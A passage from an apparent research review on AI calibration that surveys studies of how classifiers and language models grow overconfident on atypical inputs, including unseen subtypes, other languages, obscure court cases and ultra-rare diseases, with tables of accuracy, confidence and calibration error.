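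The researchers used Alpaca 7B, a small open language model from 2023, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, news articles by subject, and questions by the type of answer they call for. They divided the prompts for each task into four groups by negative log-likelihood.

| Task | Accuracy, most typical to most atypical quarter | ECE, most typical to most atypical quarter |
|---|---|---|
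| Film reviews | 88.7%, 85.1%, 79.5%, 75.6% | 2.3%, 2.4%, 5.1%, 6.3% |
| News articles | 68.1%, 67.1%, 65.7%, 58.0% | 18.0%, 16.5%, 16.9%, 20.2% |
| Question types | 74.4%, 68.0%, 59.2%, 54.4% | 13.9%, 21.7%, 23.8%, 20.7% |

Accuracy falls at every step on all three tasks, but ECE rises at every step only on film reviews. The film review result may partly reflect review length, because length also raises negative log-likelihood. So the 2023 evidence that calibration worsens with atypicality is much stronger for classifiers than for language models.

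### New subtypes of familiar categories

In August 2026, Su and colleagues tested image classifiers on unfamiliar inputs without having to estimate how atypical each input was. They trained the classifiers to name broad categories, such as "dog", from photographs of some subtypes of each category, then tested them on subtypes left out of training. The correct answer was always a category that the classifier had been trained to name.

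In the largest test, from ImageNet, the classifiers learned 25 categories from 383 subtypes and then had to classify 3,872 new ones. In another, from the wildlife collection iNaturalist, they learned 25 biological orders from 3,427 species and then had to place 3,427 new species in the same orders. Two smaller tests covered living things and manufactured objects, with two familiar and two new subtypes in each category, and a fifth used low-resolution images. The five architectures ranged from AlexNet, from 2012, to the more modern ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T.

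On new subtypes, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on iNaturalist and by 29 to 40 on the other four tests, while confidence fell by 2 to 16. The results for ResNet-50, a network of intermediate age, show the pattern:

| Test | Familiar subtypes: accuracy, confidence | New subtypes: accuracy, confidence | Confidence gap, familiar and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0%, 93.4% | 60.7%, 82.3% | 2.4, 21.6 points |
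| Living things | 89.2%, 93.4% | 56.8%, 84.4% | 4.2, 27.6 points |
| Manufactured objects | 84.0%, 88.1% | 45.3%, 71.8% | 4.1, 26.5 points |
| iNaturalist | 76.2%, 86.6% | 63.6%, 82.9% | 10.4, 19.3 points |

Confidence also got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Error-ranking AUROC fell by 0.05 on iNaturalist and by 0.15 to 0.18 on the other tests. A system that used this confidence to decide when to answer would therefore make many more errors at the same answer rate.

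The variety of the training examples made a large difference to calibration on new subtypes. In the ImageNet test, overconfidence on new subtypes tended to be highest for categories with few training subtypes, while "dog", with 117, stayed calibrated. The rank correlation between overconfidence and the number of training subtypes was −0.82. Su and colleagues then increased the number of training subtypes from one to four while keeping the number of training images per category the same, which reduced the rise in ECE on new subtypes from 31 points to 23.

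### Matching the loss of accuracy

Su and colleagues tested whether confidence always falls this little when a classifier loses accuracy. They damaged photographs of familiar subtypes with up to 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths. For each kind, they estimated the strength at which accuracy would fall as much as it did on new subtypes, and measured how far confidence fell at that strength.

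Averaged over four of the tests, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by about 28 points both on corrupted images and on new subtypes. Its confidence fell by 17.3 points on corrupted images and 9.9 points on new subtypes, or about 60% and 35% of the loss in accuracy. Confidence fell more on corrupted images in all four tests, although on iNaturalist only three kinds of corruption were mild enough to match the accuracy loss on new subtypes.

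Corruption also makes the classifier overconfident, but less so. A blurred photograph looks different from the training images, while a photograph of a new species can be as sharp and well lit as they are.

### Why recalibration and novelty scores helped only partly

Su and colleagues also tried to correct the overconfidence with temperature scaling. They chose the scaling constant using held-out photographs of familiar subtypes, as a developer with no examples of new subtypes would have to. For ResNet-50 on the 25 ImageNet categories, this lowered ECE from 2.5% to 1.4% on familiar subtypes but only from 21.7% to 17.8% on new ones.

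The correction was too small because the constant had to suit the familiar photographs, on which the classifier was overconfident by only about 2 points. On iNaturalist, the classifier was overconfident by about 10 points on familiar species, so the correction was larger, and ECE on new species fell from 19.3% to 8.3%. A more flexible method that adjusts each category separately did worse than temperature scaling on new subtypes in three of the four tests, perhaps because it fitted the familiar subtypes too closely.

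A constant chosen on the new subtypes themselves removes most of the gap. But to apply it only where it is needed, a system has to recognise which photographs show new subtypes, and standard novelty scores did this poorly. A low-confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar photographs flagged only 12–16% of new ones, and 6% on iNaturalist.

Distance from the training categories in the network's internal features was slightly worse than chance at telling new subtypes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.47. A network trained only to label dogs as "dog" doesn't need to preserve the differences between breeds, so a new breed can land among the familiar ones. This distance is closely related to the main atypicality estimate that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for classifiers. Such an estimate can miss new subtypes entirely, and sorting inputs by it would then hide some of the worst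 overconfidence.

Pretraining the network to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 finer classes helped somewhat. The AUROC of the distance score rose from 0.45 to 0.75. On new subtypes, confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2, while accuracy fell by almost the same amount as without pretraining, and ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2. Language models may do better because they learn from far broader data, but Su and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

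### Hard and easy questions for language models

Language models also fail to adjust their confidence enough when questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They preregistered the study, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' mean stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

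Whether the models were overconfident or underconfident depended on the questions. They tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 58.6%. On science questions and reading comprehension, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. But these sets differ in subject and format as well as in difficulty.

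Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty of its questions. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability, so the test can score each stated probability directly, without collecting many right and wrong answers. The tables also give the highest probability that any guess could achieve, which measures difficulty without relying on anyone's judgment.

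For the one-year range, the hardest version, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the easiest, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two, while the true probability rose by 82. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long known as the hard-easy effect.

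Michael and colleagues measured the effect as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't fall at all. The average was 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the six chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

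The reasoning models were only slightly better than the chat models at guessing ages. Their guesses had an average probability of 54.2% of falling within the range, compared with 52.8% for the chat models, so nearly all the difference between the groups was in how well they judged their guesses. Reasoning may not be the only cause, since the groups also differ in model size and age. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192. Some models may also have seen the life tables in training.

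GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which shows that newer models still have the problem. But that test doesn't vary difficulty as LifeEval does, so we can't use it to determine whether the hard-easy effect has shrunk further.

### Regression to the mean

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, even without a general tendency to overconfidence. Suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of being right on half its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, for an average of 60%. It can judge only roughly which questions are hard, so its confidence moves half as far from 60% as the true chance does. It states 75% on the easy questions, which is 15 points too low, and 45% on the hard ones, which is 15 points too high. Its average confidence is still 60%, the same as its average accuracy.

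If the assistant also adds 10 points to its confidence in every answer, it will be underconfident by 5 points on easy questions and overconfident by 25 on hard ones. The LifeEval results resemble this pattern, with a larger error on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

Moving confidence towards the average is sensible when an assistant can't tell which questions are hard. This justification is weaker on LifeEval, because the question states how close the guess has to be. A model that used this information properly would give low confidence for a one-year range, which is very hard to hit.

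### What remains when difficulty is held fixed

LifeEval questions all have nearly the same form, so their difficulty has little to do with atypicality. Yet the models were overconfident by about 25 points on the hardest ones. If an assistant is equally overconfident on questions about rare diseases, difficulty alone could be the cause.

Atypical inputs have lower accuracy than typical ones at equal confidence, but this doesn't show that atypicality itself is the cause, because noisy confidence would produce the same gap for any harder group of inputs. Suppose average accuracy is 90% on typical inputs and 50% on atypical ones, and confidence is noisy enough that the best estimate of an answer's accuracy is halfway between its stated confidence and its group's average accuracy. Answers with 80% confidence will then be right about 85% of the time on typical inputs and 65% on atypical ones.

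The corruption test by Su and colleagues is better evidence, because it compares inputs that reduce the classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Confidence still differed by about 7 points, which difficulty alone can't explain. But corrupted images are also atypical, so the test compares two kinds of atypical input, rather than atypical inputs with typical ones of equal difficulty. It suggests that overconfidence is worse when the unfamiliarity is hard for the model to detect.

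They also checked whether difficulty could explain the differences between the 25 ImageNet categories. The number of training subtypes predicted overconfidence on new subtypes, but accuracy on familiar subtypes did not. This evidence is only suggestive because there are so few categories, and a category whose familiar subtypes are easy may still have difficult new ones.

For language models, the equivalent test would compare common and rare questions that a model answers equally accurately. If confidence is higher on the rare ones, atypicality has its own effect on confidence. If it isn't, making confidence respond more to difficulty in general should fix the overconfidence, and a correction based on atypicality would add little. The distinction matters less to users, who get overconfident answers to their unusual questions either way.

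### The same questions in other languages

Translating a question comes closer to holding difficulty fixed, because its content stays the same while the amount of training text in its language changes. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave two sets of human-translated multiple-choice questions to eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One set covered general knowledge in 15 languages, and the other tested reading comprehension in 122. The researchers measured confidence as the probability a model gave to the option it chose.

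On the general knowledge questions, Aya, a family of multilingual models, was overconfident in every language. Its accuracy was 57.4% in English and averaged 45.5% in the other languages, while its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 20.7% to 26.8%. If nearly all of that error is overconfidence, its mean confidence fell from about 78% to 72%, about half as much as its accuracy did. We would expect this pattern if the argument for lower confidence is right.

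Llama 3's ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in other languages, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to underconfidence. If they are right, the model's confidence fell more than its accuracy in less familiar languages, and lowering confidence further would make calibration worse.

The figures for single languages make this harder to interpret. In Arabic, Llama 3 had an accuracy of 38.2% and an ECE of 33.1%. If that error is all underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 5%, but the most probable of four options must have at least 25% if their probabilities sum to one. The model may have given much of its probability to tokens other than the four letters, which is not the same as doubting its answer. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23.1% and its ECE was 41.9%. Underconfidence can account for at most 23.1 points of that, so some of the error must be overconfidence. Zhou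 and colleagues report that other languages remain at a disadvantage under different scoring methods and in open-ended questions, but the direction of the error may depend on the method.

Broader training seems to narrow the calibration gap between English and other languages. Qwen2.5 was trained on text in 29 languages, and its average ECE was 5.5 points higher in other languages than in English. For Qwen3, which was trained on twice as much text in 119 languages, the difference was 1.6 points. Olmo 3 was the only one of the eight families with a higher ECE in English (28.7%) than in other languages (27.2%).

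Confidence also separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well outside English in all eight families, with AUROC lower by 0.06 to 0.16. So even when a model's average confidence is about right in another language, its confidence in each answer is less useful for deciding which answers to trust. On the reading questions, Llama 3's AUROC and Brier score both tended to be better in languages more common on the web.

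But calibration error doesn't always grow as a language becomes rarer, because a model that gets few answers right can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough. In Yoruba, which has little text online, Llama 3 answered 27.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its ECE was 8.2% in Yoruba and 18.2% in Spanish, where it answered 52.0% correctly.

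Some of the lost calibration may be recoverable from the models' earlier layers. Zhou and colleagues computed the probability of the final answer at each layer. Calibration improved through the last layer in English, but in nearly all other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse, perhaps because later training on mostly English examples had shaped the final layer.

### Unreadable prompts

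A string of random characters from several scripts is about as atypical as a prompt can be. The right response is to say that it is unreadable and ask what the user meant. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) gives examples in which models identified such prompts as unreadable but kept generating text.

An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote "I'm confused" and that it needed to stop, then generated about 18,000 more tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano wrote that it should ask for clarification, then generated more than 19,000 tokens of further analysis. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a suitable short reply and labelled it final, but kept revising it until it reached the limit of about 20,000 tokens.

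Eshra and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not measure confidence, so the examples don't show how often this happens or whether the models' confidence was too high. They do show that recognising an unfamiliar input isn't enough if the model doesn't act on it. Even perfectly calibrated confidence would not have ended these responses unless it had been used to decide when to stop.

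The researchers also estimated how often two commercial models gave extremely long responses to prompts of this kind. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of them. In nearly all of these cases, it used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached that length on about 0.03% of prompts, although a safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts in its initial sample.

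## Little-known facts and obscure court cases

Facts about people, places and court cases are convenient for studying atypicality because researchers can estimate how well known each subject is without asking a model. They can count the views of a Wikipedia page, the papers on a research topic, or the later judgments that cite a case. The level of the court is another rough guide, since lawyers across the United States study Supreme Court decisions but few people read most rulings of the district courts, where federal cases begin.

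*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' factual knowledge, combines several such counts, including page views, links and entry length, into a scale. It also gives each type of entity, such as fictional characters, a weight based on the average question score for that type. The weight may help predict errors, but it makes the scale a worse measure of atypicality, because the scale then partly reflects how difficult the questions are for models.

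### Recall by popularity

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered a question more accurately when more of their training documents mentioned the relevant person or thing. Mallen and colleagues found that year that models' memory was reliable only for popular entities.

More recent models show the same tendency. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for whether its details matched a real publication and whether it was relevant. For 16 models of known size, the researchers fitted the formula

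quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is the curve that logistic regression uses. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.26 on climate change and 0.04 on rural school dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. So the large model does only slightly better on the obscure topic than the small one does on the famous topic. The formula accounts for about 60% of the variation in scores.

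The correlation between a topic's popularity and the quality of the references was close to zero for two of the 38 models (−0.04 for Grok 3 and 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro), compared with a median of 0.55. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 0.85 over all topics, which left little room for popular topics to score higher. But it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, so a model with a correlation near zero can still do badly on the rarest topic.

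A model can also store a rare fact but be unable to produce it when asked. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the text that precedes it on the page. They counted it as recalled if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

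Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning narrowed that gap from about 21 points to 12.5. So for the strongest models, the main difficulty with these rare facts is recalling them. But Wikipedia covers fairly prominent facts, and a model may never have stored the details of an obscure court ruling.

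### Saying less about obscure things

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they knew about an entity, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured popularity by the number of entries about each entity in Wikidata, a public database. The results for three models differed:

| Model | Statements that the sources supported, least to most popular group | Reference facts that the model supplied, least to most popular group |
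|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69%, 64%, 62% | 34%, 34%, 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37%, 43%, 48% | 35%, 37%, 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46%, 43%, 43% | 9%, 9%, 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular entities by both measures. Popularity made little difference for Llama 4 Scout, which supplied few of the facts about any group. GPT-5.4 supplied fewer facts about obscure entities, but the sources supported more of what it wrote.

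GPT-5.4 was doing something similar to selective prediction, and the prompt encouraged this by suggesting 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects, as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and none for subjects the model didn't know. Training may also have contributed, since Badhe and colleagues report that training on human feedback can teach models to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. Still, when given the names of 100 things that don't exist, GPT-5.4 supplied facts about 22 of them, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91 for Llama 4 Scout.

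Unlike these studies, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* measures confidence, in models that recommend Amazon products. It groups customers by the popularity of the product that the model should have recommended. From popular to obscure products, the share of recommendations that matched an item in the catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for Claude. Mean confidence hardly changed, and expected calibration error (ECE) on the obscure products reached 58.8% for the Mistral model and 34.9% for Claude.

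Recommending products is a different task from recalling facts. PopQA, a question set by Mallen and colleagues, would allow a closer test because it covers entities of varying popularity. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured stated confidence on PopQA and found an expected calibration error of 49% for Qwen2.5-3B and 57% for Llama-3.2-3B. It did not separate popular entities from obscure ones.

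### Testing models on 15,000 federal cases

Legal cases allow a more detailed test, because researchers can ask the same questions about famous and obscure ones. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts) and put more than 800,000 queries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2.

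The easiest of their fourteen tasks were to state whether a case existed, which court decided it, its citation and who wrote the opinion. Four more were to state whether the court affirmed or reversed, what the opinion said in some passage, which authority it cited, and when the Supreme Court overruled it. The hardest were to state whether two decisions agreed, and to describe a case's facts, procedural posture, later history, central question and holding (the legal rule it established).

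For nine tasks, the researchers checked the answers against legal records. For the other five, they asked each question twice and used GPT-4 to check for contradictions. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but a model can also repeat the same mistake, so this method gives only a minimum error rate. GPT-4's answers about the holding contradicted each other in 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district court cases.

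On the nine tasks with known answers, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Averaged over tasks, errors were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. Dahl and colleagues measured the prominence of Supreme Court cases with PageRank, which ranks a case highly if other highly ranked cases cite it. Errors became less common as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above the 90th percentile.

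Comparing cases by PageRank gives better evidence that obscurity causes errors than comparing them by level of court, because the level also changes how hard some questions are. For example, when a model is asked which court decided a case, a citation to the *U.S. Reports* shows that it was the Supreme Court, but for lower-court cases the model has to choose among 13 courts of appeals or 94 district courts. GPT-4's error rates on this question were 0% for the Supreme Court, 49% for the courts of appeals and 83% for the district courts.

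The study also doesn't count refusals to answer as errors. Dahl and colleagues describe refusals as generally rare, but refusals may explain an odd result for citations. When the prompt included three examples, GPT-4 gave a wrong citation for 69% of Supreme Court cases but only 27% of district court cases.

Models also had high error rates in some well-known areas of law. They made the most errors on the oldest and newest Supreme Court cases, and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969. A new ruling may be important, but commentators have had little time to write about it. Among the courts of appeals, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a court's reputation doesn't reliably predict how well a model knows its decisions.

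### Confidence at different levels of court

Dahl and colleagues measured confidence by sampling ten answers to each question and counting how many agreed with the model's most probable answer. Across the tasks with known answers, ECE was 5.7% for PaLM 2, 9.9% for GPT-3.5, 19.0% for GPT-4 and 42.1% for Llama 2. All four were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2's ECE was probably so high partly because, when the prompt included examples, nearly all its answers denied that the real cases existed.

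The researchers conclude that calibration is worse for lower courts, but their results for individual tasks are less consistent. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a rough estimate of GPT-4's mean confidence, if nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence and it seldom refused to answer:

| Task | Supreme Court: accuracy, confidence | Courts of appeals: accuracy, confidence | District courts: accuracy, confidence |
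|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the court | 100%, 100% | 51%, 85% | 17%, 31% |
| Naming the opinion's author | 20%, 66% | 4%, 40% | 8%, 40% |

When GPT-4 identified which court had decided a case, its accuracy was 49 points lower for the courts of appeals than for the Supreme Court, but its confidence was only about 15 points lower. The argument for lower confidence predicts this pattern. For the district courts, however, confidence was much lower too, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from about 34 points to 14.

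When GPT-4 named an opinion's author, its confidence fell more than its accuracy between the Supreme Court and the district courts. Its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. GPT-4 was overconfident everywhere except on the trivial question of which court decided a Supreme Court case, so lower confidence would have helped. But the gap between confidence and accuracy was not largest for cases from the lowest courts.

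### Why models name famous judges

When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is known for his dissent in *Dred Scott*.

This habit causes overconfidence because a wrong answer can be as consistent as a right one. Suppose a model can't identify the author of an old opinion and names Story in eight samples out of ten. If confidence is measured by agreement between samples, its confidence in that answer is 80%. But if Story wrote a tenth of the opinions that the model can't identify, the answer has a 10% chance of being right. A model that spread its guesses over all the plausible justices would have lower confidence. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* found a similar preference for familiar names in multiple-choice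 questions.

A tendency to favour certain answers may also explain why GPT-4 was so overconfident when it named courts of appeals. A model that is guessing among only 13 courts can easily pick the same well-known one each time, while guesses among 94 district courts are more likely to vary.

### Legal confidence in newer models

No published study appears to have measured how a legal assistant's confidence changes with the prominence of a case. Dahl and colleagues used PageRank as a measure of prominence when they analyzed errors, but they broke down calibration only by model, task and level of court. Later legal studies that measure confidence don't group their questions by prominence either.

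The closest paper is *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026), which compares questions about Saudi Arabia's data protection law with questions about the GDPR, the European Union's much better-known equivalent. Of the models' 90 fabricated citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. Mean confidence in the fabricated citations was 91%, so it must have been at least 90% for the Saudi ones, even if it was 100% for the eight GDPR ones. This shows that models can be very confident in errors about an obscure law. To find the confidence gap for each law, we would also need the models' confidence in their correct answers.

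Models repeated certain answers here as well. They wrongly cited Article 13 of the Saudi law 12 times and Article 7 ten times, sometimes in reply to questions that had no valid answer.

Newness seems to cause a similar problem. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Perplexity AI and Meta AI. On modern cases about statutes, their accuracy fell, but their mean self-rated confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10. In one case, Meta AI rated its confidence 10 out of 10 although it had missed that an earlier ruling had been recalled. Meta AI made high-confidence errors in 31.7% of cases, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT.

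*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) grouped French court decisions by whether legal annotators agreed about them. Every model had a higher expected calibration error where the annotators disagreed. That suggests calibration worsens on hard legal questions, but it doesn't show whether calibration also worsens on obscure ones.

### What retrieval changes

Many legal AI assistants search a database for relevant documents and give them to the model before it answers. A case that is rare in the training data can therefore still be easy to find. The assistant's accuracy depends more on whether the search finds the case and the model interprets it correctly than on whether the model learned the case in training.

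Suppose a model working from memory is right about 80% of famous cases and 10% of obscure ones. Suppose also that a search tool finds the right document for 95% of famous cases and 70% of obscure ones, and that the model is right 95% of the time when it has that document. When the search fails, the model is as accurate as it was from memory. With the search tool, its accuracy is about 94% on famous cases (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80) and 70% on obscure ones (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10). The difference shrinks from 70 percentage points to about 25.

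An assistant with retrieval should therefore base its confidence mainly on the documents it found. On obscure cases, it should state 95% confidence when it has the right document and 10% when it doesn't, instead of 70% every time. Rarity still matters because it makes a failed search more likely and leaves the model with less knowledge to fall back on.

Current models can read an unfamiliar ruling well. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. The models read each full decision and judged whether it supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The best model was 97% accurate, although few of these decisions can have attracted much commentary before the models were trained. But the models had more trouble noticing missing support than contradictions, and plausible invented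 citations reduced their accuracy the most.

Failing to detect missing information is a serious weakness in an assistant that relies on search. In a pilot test for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna chose legal holdings from lists of options. When a list left out the correct holding, as a failed search might, the model still chose a wrong one 60% of the time, with a mean confidence of 91%. Withholding answers below 90% confidence reduced the errors, but finding a suitable threshold requires labelled examples.

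Extra documents can make the problem worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which leading commercial models became more confident as they received more context, even though that context was not enough to answer the question.

### People without lawyers

Many people who most need an assistant's legal help have obscure cases. Lou and Shin report that 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 had at least one party without a lawyer. In state courts, which handle about twenty million civil cases a year, the figure is around three-quarters. Dahl and colleagues tested only published federal decisions, so the error rates they measured may be lower than those for an eviction or a wage claim in a local court.

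These users also describe their problems differently than lawyers do. In a survey that Lou and Shin cite, federal judges and court clerks reported that people without lawyers often leave out important facts or bury them in a long story. An assistant may then search for the wrong thing, even if its database contains the right case.

A user may also ask about something that never happened. Dahl and colleagues tested language models with questions about dissents that judges had not written. GPT-4 accepted the false premise in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases. Llama 2 almost never did, but often only because it denied that the case or the judge existed.

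Lou and Shin argue that legal benchmarks miss these difficulties because they use questions that legal experts have already organized. Scores on such benchmarks are closer to an upper limit on the accuracy people without a lawyer can expect. An assistant calibrated on those questions could still be overconfident on the ones these people ask.

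## Rare diseases and the decision to withhold an answer

A diagnostic assistant usually returns a ranked list of possible diseases. Its developers have to choose when it should endorse the first one and when it should leave the decision to a clinician. This is called selective prediction. It can fail for rare diseases if too few of the model's first-ranked answers are right, or if its confidence does not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

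### The ceiling on selective accuracy

Suppose a model diagnoses N patients and its first suggestion is right for a share p of them. It answers for a share c of the patients and withholds its answer for the rest. The Nc answered cases can't contain more than Np right answers, because the model has no others, and they can't contain more than Nc. Dividing by Nc gives

selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p/c)

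In their August 2026 study of rare diseases, Jiang and colleagues use this known result as a first check on a model. The best of the eight small models they tested was right for 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, or 46 out of 1,000. If it answers for 100 of those 1,000 patients, at most 46 answers can be right, even if its confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. It could answer for at most 92 patients to reach a selective accuracy of 50%, and at most 57 to reach 80%.

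Recalibration can't raise this ceiling, because it changes the confidence in each answer but not the answers. To raise it, the developer needs a more accurate model, a lower answer rate or an easier definition of success. The same model lists the right disease among its first five for 8.4% of these patients, and if that counts as success, the ceiling at a 10% answer rate rises to 84%.

The ceiling seldom matters for a model that is already fairly accurate. *MedJev* (2026) describes a model that classified 36,286 medical images with 62.3% accuracy. On the 14.4% of images where the model was most confident, its accuracy was 92.7%, and the ceiling is 100%.

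### Accuracy on ultra-rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 records from a collection of patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Each record lists the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, in standard terms. The language models saw only these findings and returned up to five diseases, with a stated confidence for each. The researchers called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than ten people in a million, and less rare otherwise. The ultra-rare group had 939 patients.

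| System | First suggestion right, less rare | First suggestion right, ultra-rare | Ceiling at a 10% answer rate, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% | 7–46% |
| Five models with medical training | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% | 36–76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% | 100% |
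| Phenotype-matching retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% | 100% |

Seven of the eight small models were right for 33% to 41% of patients with less rare diseases, and all eight were right for less than 5% of those with ultra-rare diseases. Medical training made little difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much better. However, the 22.4% overstates how well its reasoning mode did, because that mode returned no usable answer for 90 of the harder cases. On the patients that both modes answered, reasoning added only 1.9 percentage points.

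The retriever, which is not a language model, compares the patient's findings with a published profile of each of 8,553 diseases and gives more weight to findings that few diseases share. Its accuracy is hard to measure because the patient records and the disease profiles often come from the same publications. With no correction for this overlap, it was right for 49.4% of ultra-rare patients. The 25.6% figure comes from deleting any finding in the correct disease's profile that is supported only by the patient's own source publication. A stricter correction deletes every finding that this publication supports, even if others support it too, which lowers accuracy to 5.2%.

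The stricter correction removes real medical knowledge, while the milder one probably leaves some overlap, because one curator's account created 98.7% of the patient records. On 243 ultra-rare patients from three independent collections, the retriever was right 23.0% of the time, which favours the upper end of the range, but its accuracy varied from 0% to 53.8% across the collections. The language models may also have read some of these case reports in training, and nobody corrected their scores for that. It is therefore unclear whether the retriever is better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

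The drop in the small models' accuracy on ultra-rare diseases depends on whether every patient or every disease counts equally. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic disease, accounts for 35% of the patients in the less rare group. If every disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy is only about 10% on less rare diseases, and it falls by a factor of two to six on ultra-rare ones.

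How much has been written about a disease may also explain more of the fall in accuracy than its prevalence does. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of published case reports that found accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but was linked to how often medical papers mention them. To separate the two effects, Jiang and colleagues compared diseases with similar numbers of patients in their own collection, using those numbers as a rough proxy for how much has been written about each disease. The gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases hardly shrank, but the most closely matched comparison had only 13 pairs of diseases.

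### Stated confidence on the same patients

For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the small models, ECE rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. Its accuracy fell from 41% to 4%. If nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, its mean confidence fell only from about 83% to 77%. These confidence figures are rough because the researchers matched disease names a little more loosely for ECE than for accuracy.

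Grouping patients by their final diagnosis exaggerates the model's overconfidence on rare diseases, as it does for rare classes of photographs. But this can't fully explain the overconfidence, since the model was also overconfident by about 40 points on the less rare diseases.

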